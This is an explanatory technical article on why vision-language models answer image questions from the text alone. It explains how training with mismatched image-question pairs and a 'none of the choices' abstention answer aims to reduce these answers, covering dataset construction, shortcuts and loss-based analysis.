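# Training vision-language models on mismatched images with a "none of the choices" answer to reduce hallucination

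## How vision-language models answer without using the image

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text. People use these models to read documents, describe photographs and answer questions about medical scans. The models may answer from the wording of a question alone, even when the image is blank, missing or of something else. One way developers try to correct this is to pair some training questions with mismatched images and teach the model to decline by answering "none of the choices."

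### Image encoder, projector and language model

Most vision-language models join three neural networks. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (Zhou, Hong et al., 2025) describes this arrangement in LLaVA, an open model family from 2023. The image encoder, pretrained on pictures, turns the image into a series of numerical vectors. The projector, often no more than two layers deep, converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the converted vectors with the question and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder et al., 2026) uses models of the same design, in which the image vectors come before the question and the language model processes the whole sequence like ordinary text. This design does not require the language model to use the image vectors, and the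 language model has already learned from a vast amount of text which answers tend to follow which questions.

Training usually has two stages. In the first, developers train only the projector, using images with captions; LLaVA-1.5 had about 558,000 of them. The second stage is instruction tuning, in which developers fine-tune the model on examples that each contain an instruction, here with an image, and the desired response. LLaVA-1.5 had about 665,000 examples at this stage. For each one the training loss is

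−log p(response | image, instruction),

which is small when the model assigns the desired response a high probability. The formula has no term for where that probability comes from, so a model can do well on many examples while making little use of the image.

A vision-language model hallucinates when it states something the image does not support, such as mentioning an absent object or getting a colour wrong. One common measure, CHAIR, counts the objects that a model mentions when describing photographs but that do not appear in the photographs' labels. When Zhou and colleagues ran it on 500 photographs, 13.4% of the objects that a standard LLaVA-1.5 model mentioned were missing from the labels.

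### The textual prior

Zhou and colleagues also give an example of a model being right without the image. Asked "What color is the plate?", a language model with no image input correctly answers "White", a likely colour for a plate. A model's textual prior is the answer it predicts from the text alone, before it receives the image.

A model can correctly say that a plate is white without using the picture, because its prior is that plates are white. The same model may well call a blue plate white. To measure how much the picture contributes, Zhou and colleagues compare the log-probability of the correct response when the model is given the picture and when it is given random noise instead. For the white plate, the difference should be small, because the answer was already probable without the picture.

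### The MIRAGE study

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 by a group at Stanford University, tested how far this goes in commercial models. The group wrote 200 questions that presuppose an image, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them as text with no image attached. The questions cover 20 categories, including radiology, handwriting, satellite views and paintings. The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro from Google, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic. GPT-5 then judged only whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. A response that did neither counted as a mirage. The term now covers any answer given as if the image supported the question when it does not, including answers to blank or unrelated images.

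Every model produced mirages, at an average rate above 60%. Adding a routine instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate, and most models then answered confidently 90% to 100% of the time. All these figures are for models accessed through APIs. In the companies' own chat applications, the models acknowledged the missing image more often, but adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt raised the mirage rate again.

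The invented descriptions were specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342" and put the size of a crowd at exactly 98 people. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with the textbook features of that tissue. Gemini 3 Pro also reported a large stroke in the left half of the brain, although there was no scan. Asadi and colleagues then asked this model for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind, falsely telling it that an image was attached. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but diagnoses of disease were more common when taken together, with melanoma and a severe form of heart attack prominent among them. An image that fails to upload could therefore lead to an alarming report with no sign that anything went wrong.

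The group also tested four of the models on six standard benchmarks, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 five-option medical questions, GPT-5.1 answered 65.5% correctly with the images and 43.9% without them. Random guessing would give about 20%, so chance explains less than half of its score without the images.

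Models can also get many answers from the wording of the questions. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, leaving out the X-rays. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed the large vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is a serious problem for the benchmark, since its wording evidently gives answers away. The result is weaker evidence about what a given model does when it has an image, and Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images.

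The models may have been doing more than guessing. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was gone and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the comparison. They infer that a model answering as though it had an image uses patterns in the questions that it does not use when told to guess. But they did not examine the model's internals, and the extra instruction may have changed the answers in other ways.

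### Measurements on later models

Models released since then still answer many questions without the image. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models, among them Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,116 questions about laboratory data such as spectra and microscope images. The models' answers were correct 35.5% of the time with the images and 21.0% with the text alone, even though the benchmark had been screened to remove or revise every question that a model could answer from text. Only 9.2% of the text-only responses stated that the image was missing, but the prompt requested an answer, which discourages abstention.

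How much the image matters depends heavily on the task. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested three recent open models without images: Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma4-31B and GLM-4.6V-Flash. Accuracy barely changed on some tasks but dropped by up to 60 percentage points on visually dependent ones. Gemma4-31B reached 100% without images on one multiple-choice task with a fixed layout.

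Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, found a similar spread. They tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 4,751 questions from ten benchmarks, first with the images and then without. The table gives averages over the five models for half the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Question format | Answered despite the missing image | Accuracy without image | Accuracy with image |
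|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | mostly open-ended | 33% | 9% | 84% |
| DocVQA (documents) | mostly open-ended | 39% | 12% | 89% |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | yes/no and open-ended | 48% | 31% | 67% |
| ReXVQA (chest X-rays) | multiple choice | 75% | 61% | 74% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | multiple choice | 86% | 57% | 60% |

Without the image, the models declined to answer fairly often on documents and street signs, where the answer depends almost entirely on the image. They almost never declined on microscopy, where adding the image raised accuracy by three points. The multiple-choice rows include lucky guesses. GPT-5.5 returned an empty response to 79% of the questions without images, which lowered the share of answered questions.

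A model may receive no image, a blank image, or the wrong image. A wrong image is in-domain if it is the same kind as the right one, such as another patient's chest X-ray, and out-of-domain if it is a different kind, such as a street scene in place of an X-ray. The mirage rate is the share of blank or wrong-image inputs that receive a mirage answer. A model could bring this rate to zero by refusing every question, so it should be reported with a measure of false abstention, which means declining to answer when the image supports an answer.

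*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on blank images and on both kinds of wrong image. Its reported rates are mirages as a share of all inputs, including the quarter that had the right image, so they cannot exceed 75%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest reported rate, 57.3%, which corresponds to a mirage rate of 76% as defined above. GPT-5.4's 72.6% corresponds to 97%.

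These numbers are probably too high. The judge in that study checked only for expressed uncertainty, so a response that accurately described the wrong image would still count as a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues gave their judge a caption of the image the model had received and did not count such descriptions as mirages. They found mirage rates between 45.0% and 88.2% for ten open models before any remedial training. A judge that read only the response gave rates between 70.0% and 97.9% for the same models. Human annotators checked a sample from the model with the lowest rate, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and estimated that it treated 39% of unusable inputs as if they supported the question.

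### Mirage and ordinary hallucination

A mirage is a hallucination in the broad sense, since the image does not support what the model states, but Asadi and colleagues distinguish the two. In ordinary hallucination, the model has a valid image and gets a detail wrong or adds one. In a mirage, the model has no relevant image but answers as though it did. For example, if a photograph shows only bread on a white plate, a model that sees it and mentions a knife has hallucinated in the ordinary sense. A model that is asked the plate's color, receives a black rectangle instead of the photograph, and answers "white" has produced a mirage. Measuring accuracy can catch the invented knife but miss the mirage, because "white" is the correct answer.

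Detecting whether a model is ignoring an image that does belong to the question is harder. Ben-Levi and colleagues compared a model's answers to the same question with and without its image. If both runs gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the with-image answer mirage-like. A linear classifier that read the internal activations of two open models could then tell mirage-like answers from others in 57% to 75% of cases, where chance is 50%. They hypothesize two mechanisms, one in which the model answers straight from the textual prior and another in which it forms an internal representation of a picture that is not there. The labels are open to doubt, because the two answers may also agree when the image confirms what the text already made likely.

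The cases a remedy might address differ in what the model has to check. It can recognise a black rectangle without reading the question, and it needs only a rough comparison to notice a street scene in place of an X-ray. It needs a closer comparison to detect another patient's X-ray, and it must attend to one small region to notice that a knife is missing from an otherwise correct photograph. A fall in the mirage rate therefore does not establish a fall in ordinary hallucination.

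The remedy adds mismatched pairs to instruction tuning. These are training examples in which the instruction is about a different image from the one shown. For each pair, the model is trained to output an abstention target, such as "none of the choices" or a sentence declining to answer. Does a model trained this way learn to check the image before it answers, and does it also check small details when the image matches the question?

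## How the mismatched training examples are built

Shuffling the images in a set of images and questions is an easy way to make mismatched pairs. It is harder to ensure that a model must compare the image with the question to find the right output.

### A worked example

For instance, the original data might pair a photograph of bread on a white plate with the question "What color is the plate?", the options "A. blue B. white C. green", and the answer "white." The builder first adds a fourth option, "D. none of the choices." The question and options then stay the same in every version, and only the image and the target answer change.

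| Version | Image | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | Bread on a white plate | B |
| Blank | Black rectangle | D |
| In-domain wrong image | Bowl of soup on a kitchen table, no plate in view | D |
| Out-of-domain wrong image | Chest X-ray | D |

The matched version is an ordinary instruction-tuning example. To make each mismatched version, the builder replaces the photograph, checks that the new one does not answer the question, and changes the target to D, "none of the choices." If the new photograph showed toast on a blue plate, the correct target would be A, and training on D would teach the model to ignore a plate that is in the image. The builder can discard such a photograph or keep it as a second matched example.

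The finished pairs go into the training set alongside ordinary examples. The loss formula stays the same, so training raises the probability of the target answer given the image and text, whether that answer is B or D.

Only the target should count toward the loss, and this is easy to get wrong in code. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) fine-tuned models on questions with deliberately similar wrong answers. In the first version of the code, 97% of the positions that counted toward the loss were image placeholders. Training with that version cut LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on an independent set of counting questions from 63.1% to 12.6%.

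### The same question with a right and a wrong image

If the training set paired the plate question only with wrong images, a model could learn to answer "none of the choices" whenever a question contained the word "plate." If that option appeared only in mismatched pairs, a model could learn to choose it whenever it was listed. The builder therefore also keeps a matched version of each question, with "none of the choices" included as a wrong answer.

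*An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms* (Kafle and Kanan, 2017) introduced an early dataset of this kind, the Task Driven Image Understanding Challenge (TDIUC). For each image, Kafle and Kanan listed objects that it does not contain, collected questions about those objects from the rest of the dataset, and sampled three of them. They called these questions "absurd" and made "Does Not Apply" the correct answer. Of the 1.65 million questions in TDIUC, 366,654 are absurd. The same question can be absurd with one image and genuine with another.

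Kafle and Kanan then trained a simple classifier on the questions without the images. It answered 96.71% of the absurd questions correctly, but only 6.77% of the same questions when they were genuine. This is probably because of how the questions were sampled. A question about a man's tie is genuine for the few images that show one and absurd for nearly all the rest, so most of its copies have the answer "Does Not Apply," and a classifier can learn to give that answer from the wording.

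So every question has to appear with both right and wrong images, in the same proportion. Ahmed and colleagues ensure this in their training method, TIDE, by using each of 3,000 questions once in each of the four versions shown in the table above. A model that ignored the image could do no better than decline every time, which would make it correct on three examples in four and wrong on every matched one.

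The images need a similar balance. TIDE's mismatched images are real images taken from other questions, so the model should decline to answer when an image appears with one question but answer when it appears with another. If all the mismatched images came from a separate collection, a model could learn to recognise that collection by its look. Blank images are the exception, since the model should always decline when shown one.

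Ahmed and colleagues also tried refusal examples without this balance. They kept the right image and wrote 36 templates for questions that no one could answer from a photograph, such as when it was taken or what happened afterwards. In these examples the question alone determines the target, and the trained model still produced mirages for most blank and wrong images.

### Choosing the wrong image

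Blank images are easy to make and never contain the answer by accident. But a model that Ahmed and colleagues trained with only blank images as mismatches still produced mirages for more than 90% of wrong images. Out-of-domain images seldom contain what the question is about. In-domain images require the model to make the closest comparison, but because they resemble the right image, they are also the most likely to contain the answer by accident.

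The builder may not need to select wrong images deliberately. In one test with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Ahmed and colleagues replaced each question's in-domain and out-of-domain images with two random images from the training set. The mirage rate after training was 5.8%, compared with 6.1% for the selected images. Their data comes from ten domains of similar size, so about one in ten random images would still have been in-domain. That share would be far smaller in a dataset with hundreds of domains, so the result may not hold there.

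Research on older models gives a reason to select mismatches rather than draw them at random. During pretraining, many of these models learned to judge whether an image and a caption belong together, with random captions as the negative examples. Dönmez, Tilli and colleagues (2023) argue in *HNC* that these mismatches are too easy to spot and leave the models poor at noticing small ones. They generated 16.4 million captions, half true and half contradicting the image in one detail, and trained several older models further on them. One of these models, ViLBERT, improved from 48.3% to 66.4% accuracy on a human-written test where chance is 50%.

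Both findings can be right. A random photograph usually has no plate in it, whereas a caption that calls a white bowl teal is wrong by one word. Training on random images may teach a model to notice that the plate is missing without teaching it to check the colour of the bowl.

### Three kinds of unsolvable question

A wrong image is one of several ways to make a multiple-choice question unsolvable. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways and builds a test set for each from MMBench, a general benchmark for vision-language models. The table applies each of the three to the plate question.

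| Kind | Example | How to build it | Questions in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent answer | White plate; options blue, green, red | Remove the correct option | 820 |
| Incompatible answer set | White plate; options Monday, Tuesday, Friday | Swap in the options of another question | 919 |
| Incompatible image and question | Chest X-ray; options blue, white, green | Swap in the image of another question | 356 |

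Mismatched pairs correspond to the last kind. "None of the choices" is a correct answer to all three, but for different reasons. When the correct answer is absent, the image fits the question, and the model has to see that the plate is white and that white is not one of the choices.

Each kind of mismatched example needs its own filters. For absent answers, Miyai and colleagues dropped questions with only two options, since removing one would leave no choice. They also dropped questions where a remaining option was close to the correct one. For example, if the correct answer "friends" is removed, "colleagues" may still be a fair answer. They removed existing options such as "None of these options are correct," which would otherwise become true. For swapped options, they looked for sets that happened to include a suitable answer to the new question. One question asked for the best caption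 for a picture of a person holding flowers, and "Happiness," an option from another question, would be a reasonable answer.

The swapped-image set excludes questions that fit almost any picture. For a street scene, "How many plates are there?" can be correctly answered "zero", and "Is there a plate?" can be answered "no". Questions about a person's profession were also excluded, because any beautiful photograph could suggest the answer "photographer". The remaining pairs were then checked by hand. The resulting set covers 12 abilities, such as recognising actions, while the other two sets cover 18, which suggests that many questions in a general benchmark can be answered from a random picture.

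Miyai and colleagues first removed the 13% of MMBench questions that do not need an image. They began with those that GPT-4 could answer from the text alone, then checked the rest by hand. Training data needs a similar filter. "Which organ produces insulin?" has the same answer whatever the image, so teaching a model to decline it would be a mistake. But removing every question that a text-only model gets right would go too far, because it would also remove the questions this training is meant for. These have a likely answer but still depend on the image, such as "What color is the plate?", which a model can often get right by guessing "white".

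A model that declines to answer because of a mismatched image may be too cautious if the question's text already supports a diagnosis. On the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM, Ahmed and colleagues found that five models averaged 41% without the images and 43% with them.

### Accidental matches

Kafle and Kanan left yes/no and counting questions out of their absurd set, and Miyai and colleagues later did the same with theirs. Ahmed and colleagues kept yes/no questions, which make up 536 of the 4,751 in their pool. To avoid accidental matches, they group all questions that have the same wording or share an image, and always take the wrong image from another group. If the question "Is the heart enlarged?" appears with twenty X-rays, none of them can serve as a wrong image for that question.

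The paper's audit of 3,000 in-domain training pairs found two in which the new image plausibly did show what the question asked about. That count seems very low, because most chest X-rays show whether the heart is enlarged, even when their original questions were about something else. If a question about heart size is paired with one of these X-rays, the abstention target, which states that the image does not show what the question is about, would be false. The count must depend on how strictly the audit defined a match.

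A doctor who uploads the wrong patient's X-ray would want a warning, but a model can detect the error only when the question mentions something that the wrong image lacks, such as a pacemaker. If the question would suit either patient, neither the text nor the image contains any sign of the mix-up. A model cannot learn to recognize these cases, and training it to decline on them may lead it to decline on correct X-rays as well.

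A builder can instead keep the image and write a new question about something that is not there. Lovenia, Dai and colleagues (2023) did this to build the test set in *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, because only about 0.4% of the data in existing question sets has an answer such as "none" or "nobody." They asked ChatGPT to write questions from image captions. When it wrote each question in a single step, human reviewers accepted only about half, even after an automatic check. Of the questions, 12% named an object that was in the picture, and another 14% were too vague, such as "What is not included in this image?"

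A two-step procedure worked much better. ChatGPT first listed related objects that the caption did not mention, then rephrased a ready-made question about one of them. Reviewers accepted about 92% of the results. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (2023) also changes the instruction and keeps the image, but uses the examples for training. Swapping the image instead avoids writing errors because it requires no new text, but the builder still has to check whether the question fits the new image.

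### The abstention target and the options

Researchers word the abstention answer in many ways, including "none of the choices." Kafle and Kanan use "Does Not Apply." Miyai and colleagues add "None of the above" when the problem is in the answer choices and "The image and question are irrelevant" when the image does not fit the question. Kaiyang Zhou (2025) includes "None of the above" among the five choices in HumbleBench, a hallucination benchmark of 22,831 questions.

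"None of the choices" is correct for both a yellow plate and a chest X-ray, so a user who reads it cannot tell whether the list or the image is wrong. TIDE uses more specific sentences. For blank images, it uses "I can't answer this question from this image because it is blank." For wrong images, it changes the ending to state that the image does not show the subject of the question. Ahmed and colleagues also trained a model with the wrong-image sentence for all three kinds of bad input. Its mirage rate was 5.5%, compared with 6.1% with separate sentences, a difference small enough to be chance. Using separate sentences therefore seems to have little effect on the mirage rate.

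An explicit "none of the choices" option makes the output easy to score, because the model only has to produce a letter. But people rarely add this option to their own questions, and many questions have no options at all. A model that has only learned to choose a letter may not decline to answer in those cases. Miyai and colleagues therefore train on questions with and without the added option. The target is the option's letter when it is included and the sentence "I cannot answer" when it is not.

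Offering a "none of the choices" option without training a model to use it can make the model perform worse. Miyai and colleagues measure dual accuracy, the share of question pairs in which a model answers the solvable version correctly and abstains on the unsolvable one. When they added "None of the above" to questions whose correct answer was missing from the choices, LLaVA-NeXT-34B's dual accuracy fell from 53.2% to 29.9%. They suspect that the model's multiple-choice training data contained no questions for which that option was correct.

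The abstention targets in TIDE are sentences of 16 or 23 tokens, while the ordinary answers have a median length of three tokens. Summing the loss over tokens would give the abstentions much more weight, so Ahmed and colleagues average the loss over the tokens of each target.

The order of the options also matters. If "none of the choices" is always option D, a model may learn to answer D whatever the option's text is. Miyai and colleagues vary the number of options between two and four, so the last option does not always have the same letter. Chodavarapu randomises the position of the correct answer and shows that a fixed order can distort results. On an independent test of spatial relations, the standard order made one model's gain look twice as large as it was and hid another's, because the models tended to choose different options when uncertain.

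### Shortcuts through the options and the wording

A model may be able to pick "none of the choices" without reading the question. Zhang, Li and Fernando (2025), in *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, gave models the images or videos and the options from six benchmarks but left out the questions. The models still averaged 51.57%, compared with 61.11% when they had the questions. Zhang and colleagues also used CLIP, a model that scores how well text fits an image, to pick the best-matching option, which was correct 42.1% of the time.

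Suppose a question about a tissue sample offers four types of lesion, and the builder replaces the image with a street scene. No lesion fits the street, so a model can choose "none of the choices" by comparing the options with the image and ignoring the question. A model that relies on this shortcut may fail when an option fits the image but the question does not. The builder can include such cases in the training data, for example by pairing a question about the color of a plate with a photograph of a white bowl. The option "white" matches the picture, but the picture has no plate.

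Zhang and colleagues make the wrong options harder instead. One model describes the image, and a language model uses the description to write 128 wrong answers. A program groups these by meaning and picks the answer from each group that best fits the image. On a set of video questions with five options, this cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy when it wasn't shown the questions from 62.31% to 25.58%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. They designed the method for benchmarks, but it could also be used to build training data. Because the language model works from a description, some of its "wrong" answers may be true.

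Editing text creates problems that swapping images does not. Dönmez and colleagues change one word in a true caption to make a false one. Replacing "apple" with "table" in "The girl is eating an apple" gives a sentence that anyone can reject without seeing the image, so they take the new word from the same scene and require it to make sense in the sentence. They also choose words about as often as those words occur in the true captions, because otherwise a model could learn that certain words signal a false caption. They then check the positions of the objects in the image, since an edited caption may accidentally be true.

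Some of Chodavarapu's questions ask how two things in a picture relate. A program makes one of the wrong options by reversing the correct statement, which can produce nonsense such as "the pants are wearing the man." A model can reject nonsense without looking at the image, so such options are useless for teaching a model to use the image. Six models answered between 66% and 95% of 500 such relationship questions correctly when the image was plain grey, while guessing would give 33%. The program filtered out giveaway words such as "obviously," but nobody checked the questions by hand.

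### Mixing and splitting the data

The last step in building the training set is to decide how many abstention examples to include. Published sets differ widely.

| | Kafle and Kanan | Miyai and colleagues | Ahmed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1.65 million, including the test set | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Abstention share | 22% | 40% | 75% |
| Abstention examples | Questions about absent objects | Half absent answers, half wrong images | Blank, in-domain and out-of-domain images in equal numbers |
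| Target | "Does Not Apply" | Option letter or "I cannot answer" | Sentence |

Miyai and colleagues leave incompatible answer sets out of the training data because training on the other two kinds was enough for the model to handle them. A larger share of abstention examples makes a model more likely to decline questions, including valid ones. Abstention training can use little data. Ahmed and colleagues built 12,000 examples but made only 3,200 draws from them in the abstention stage.

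The builder should also separate training and test data before pairing questions with wrong images. Otherwise, a test question might have appeared in training with another image, or a test image with another question, and a model could do well from memory. Ahmed and colleagues sorted 4,746 questions into 3,141 groups by shared images and identical wording, assigned whole groups to training or testing, and only then chose wrong images from within each part. Their main test uses the same three kinds of bad input as the training data, so it does not measure how well a model handles other kinds, such as a badly cropped photograph.

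## Why the abstention answer makes the image matter in training

Because training changes a model only through the loss, what the model learns from mismatched pairs depends on how much using the image lowers the loss. On ordinary data, this reduction can be tiny. An abstention target can make it many times larger, but the model may get most of the added reduction just by checking what kind of image it has received.

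### What ordinary data reward

Suppose a training set pairs the question "What color is the plate?" with many photographs, and the plate is white in 90% of them and blue in 10%. The loss on each photograph, in bits, is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The loss is 0 bits when p is 1, 1 bit when p is 1/2, and 2 bits when p is 1/4.

A model that ignores the photographs gives the same probabilities every time. If it gives "white" 90% and "blue" 10%, its average loss is

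0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits.

Every other split gives a higher average loss. An even split gives 1 bit, and assigning 99% to "white" gives 0.677 bits because the loss on the blue plates is so high. By Gibbs' inequality, the best probabilities are always the true frequencies. A model that reads the colour correctly can reduce its loss to zero, so using the image can lower the loss by 0.469 bits per example here. If 99% of the plates were white, the reduction would be only 0.081 bits.

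The general version needs some notation. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. H(A|Q) is the lowest average loss that any model can reach from the question alone, and H(A|Q,V) is the lowest it can reach with the image as well. The difference is the conditional mutual information between the answer and the image, given the question:

I(A;V|Q) = H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V).

*Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020) also describes mutual information as the amount by which an input lowers the expected loss of the best possible predictor.

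In their Proposition 1, Ahmed and colleagues compare the model with the lowest possible loss to the best model whose answers do not change with the image. The first outputs the true answer probabilities given the question and the image, and the second outputs the true probabilities given only the question. Their average losses differ by exactly I(A;V|Q). When that is small, a model can ignore every image and still come close to the lowest possible loss. More data of the same kind would not widen this gap, because it depends only on how predictable the answers are.

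Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018) pointed out in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* that if the sky is always blue in the training data, a model can ignore the picture "without facing significant losses." They added a term to the loss that rewards the model for becoming more certain after it receives the image, whereas training on mismatched pairs changes the data.

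### What Proposition 1 assumes

The proof assumes a finite set of possible answers and a model flexible enough to represent any probabilities, and it concerns the average over the whole data distribution, not a finite training set. Under these conditions the result is exact, but it describes the lowest losses that models could reach, not the model that training produces. Ahmed and colleagues state that the loss cannot rule out a model that ignores the image, but that training will not necessarily select one. They suspect that training favors such a model because the language model is already so good at predicting text when training on images begins.

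Unlimited flexibility is the least realistic assumption. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an intercepted coded message. Mathematically, the message carries a lot of information about the opponent's plans, but someone who cannot decrypt it learns nothing. Likewise, an image can contain an answer that a particular model cannot extract.

In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) measured how much of this information small models extract during pretraining. They replaced each image with plain grey and recorded how much the loss rose, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For a model with no pretrained image encoder, the loss on document images fell from 2.35 to 1.52 nats over training, but replacing the image never raised the loss by more than 0.11 nats. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from better prediction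 of text. When the same language model had a pretrained encoder, the image lowered the loss on these documents by 47%, compared with 6% to 8% without the encoder. Because the documents were the same, a small rise in loss without the image does not prove that the questions give their answers away.

The gap also varies from word to word. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (Lee and Hwang, 2026) compared LLaVA-1.5's loss on its instruction-tuning data with real images and with blurred ones. The real image reduced the loss by 3.59 nats on "white" and 5.10 on "standing," but by only 0.03 on "a" and "the." In a long answer, few words depend on the picture, so they make up a small part of the average loss.

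Accuracy is a poor substitute for either measurement. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% without the image and 95% with it, it answers correctly both times, but its loss falls from 0.74 to 0.07 bits. So the three points of accuracy that images added on microscopy questions suggest that the gap is small, but don't measure it.

### Inputs that ordinary data leave out

Ordinary training data pair each question only with an image it is about, so the loss never includes the model's output for a blank or wrong image. Two models that agree on every matched pair have the same loss, even if one declines to answer when given a black rectangle and the other answers "white." This is the first half of Proposition 2 in Ahmed and colleagues, and it follows directly from the definition of the loss.

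The model still has to output something. The second half of the proposition supposes that it averages its answers over the images that the question makes likely:

p(a | q, no image) = Σ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q).

The sum runs over possible images v, and p̂(v | q) is the probability the model assigns to each one given the question. In the plate example, "white" would get a probability of 0.9. If one image is much more likely than the others, the sum is close to the answer for that image alone, so the model responds as if it had been shown that image.

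The loss does not force a model to average in this way, so the formula is an assumption about behaviour, not a theorem. It also covers only a missing image. It would apply to a wrong image only if the model ignored what that image shows, which is not quite what happens. When Ge and colleagues tested their model with a pretrained encoder, its loss rose by 0.89 nats with the image of a different document and by 0.82 with a plain grey image. The wrong document made the correct text slightly less probable than the grey image did, so it must have had some influence.

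The imagined-image account fits the invented diagnoses that Asadi and colleagues collected from Gemini 3 Pro. People tend to publish medical images that show something noteworthy, so the most likely image for a question about a skin lesion may well show a melanoma. This would explain why disease was so common among the diagnoses. However, Asadi and colleagues describe their own account of the mechanism as inferential.

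We cannot tell from a model's answers alone whether it imagines a picture. If p̂ matches the frequencies in the data, then by the rules of probability the sum equals p(a | q), the textual prior, so a model that goes straight from the question to the answer would produce the same probabilities as one that first forms an internal picture. Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that both mechanisms exist, and argue that removing giveaway wording from the data would help with the direct route but probably not with the internal picture. An abstention target penalises the answer whichever way the model arrived at it.

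### Adding mismatched pairs

The reasoning behind Proposition 1 extends to training data with mismatched pairs. What follows is a new derivation, not a published result. Suppose that a share r of the examples are mismatched pairs with the target "none of the choices," and let M record whether a pair matches. The derivation needs three conditions:

- Abstention is correct on every mismatched pair and on no matched pair.
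- Every question has the same share r of mismatched pairs.
- The matched pairs have the same distribution as the original data.

Under the first condition, the target reveals whether the pair matches. Predicting the target therefore amounts to predicting M and then, if the pair matches, predicting the answer A. The probabilities of the two steps multiply, so their losses add. The lowest average losses are

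without the image: H(M|Q) + (1 − r) H(A|Q)

with the image: H(M|Q,V) + (1 − r) H(A|Q,V).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the new gap:

I(M;V|Q) + (1 − r) I(A;V|Q).

The first term is the reward for noticing mismatches, and the second is the old gap, which now applies only to the matched examples.

Take r = 0.2, mismatches that the image always reveals, and an original gap of 0.05 bits. The plate question would have about that gap if one plate in 180 were blue. A model that ignores the image has to give "none of the choices" a probability of 20% every time. This costs it 2.322 bits on each mismatched pair and 0.322 bits on each matched one, an average of 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.8 × 0.322 = 0.722 bits. The old gap contributes 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.040 bits. The total is

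0.722 + 0.040 = 0.762 bits,

about fifteen times the original gap. Even if every answer were fully predictable from its question, the first 0.722 bits would remain.

The reward for detecting mismatches is largest, at one bit, when mismatched pairs make up half the data. At TIDE's 75% share, it would be 0.811 bits with a single abstention target, and the second term would shrink to 0.0125 bits. If the builder adds mismatched pairs without removing matched ones, the second term shrinks only because it is averaged over more pairs.

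The second condition is that each question has a balance of matched and mismatched images. Without that balance, the model gains less from checking the image. If 97% of the copies of a question were mismatched, a perfect check would save the model at most 0.19 bits. *The Promise of Premise* (Mahendru, Prabhu and colleagues, 2017) avoided this by giving each question one relevant and one irrelevant image. The question's wording then gives no information about M, so a perfect check saves the full bit.

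The figures also assume that the loss counts each target as a whole, as it does when the target is an option letter. TIDE averages the loss over each target's tokens, so the few tokens that decide whether the model declines contribute only part of the loss. The image still matters, but the reward for using it is smaller per example than the formula gives.

### When a topic check is enough

Suppose that every mismatched image in the plate example is a chest X-ray or a street scene. A model can choose "none of the choices" whenever the picture does not show a meal, and otherwise answer from the question alone. The table compares this model's average loss, in bits, with that of two others, assuming that each model uses the best probabilities available to it.

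| Model | Ordinary data | With 20% mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the image | 0.050 | 0.762 |
| Checks the topic, then relies on the question | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| Reads the colour of the plate | 0 | 0 |

Checking the image's topic lowers the loss by 0.722 bits. Reading the colour as well lowers it by only another 0.040 bits, which is the original gain diluted by the mismatched examples. When an image's general topic is enough to reveal the mismatch, the added term rewards the model for checking the topic but gives it no further reason to read details.

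In a remark after their proofs, Ahmed and colleagues show that the model with the lowest loss on TIDE's data does use valid images, as long as those images carry some information about the answer. But a model that only comes close to the lowest loss can still answer valid questions from the text. The topic checker in the table is such a model, since it gives the same answer for every photograph of a meal.

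An example from Lee and Hwang suggests that an image can make an answer more probable even when it matches only part of it. They measured how different photographs changed LLaVA-1.5's loss, before instruction tuning, on the answer "A white cat sitting on the floor next to his bowl". The right photograph lowered the loss by 0.923, and one of a dog raised it by 0.520. A photograph of a cat still lowered it by 0.409, even though the cat was not white.

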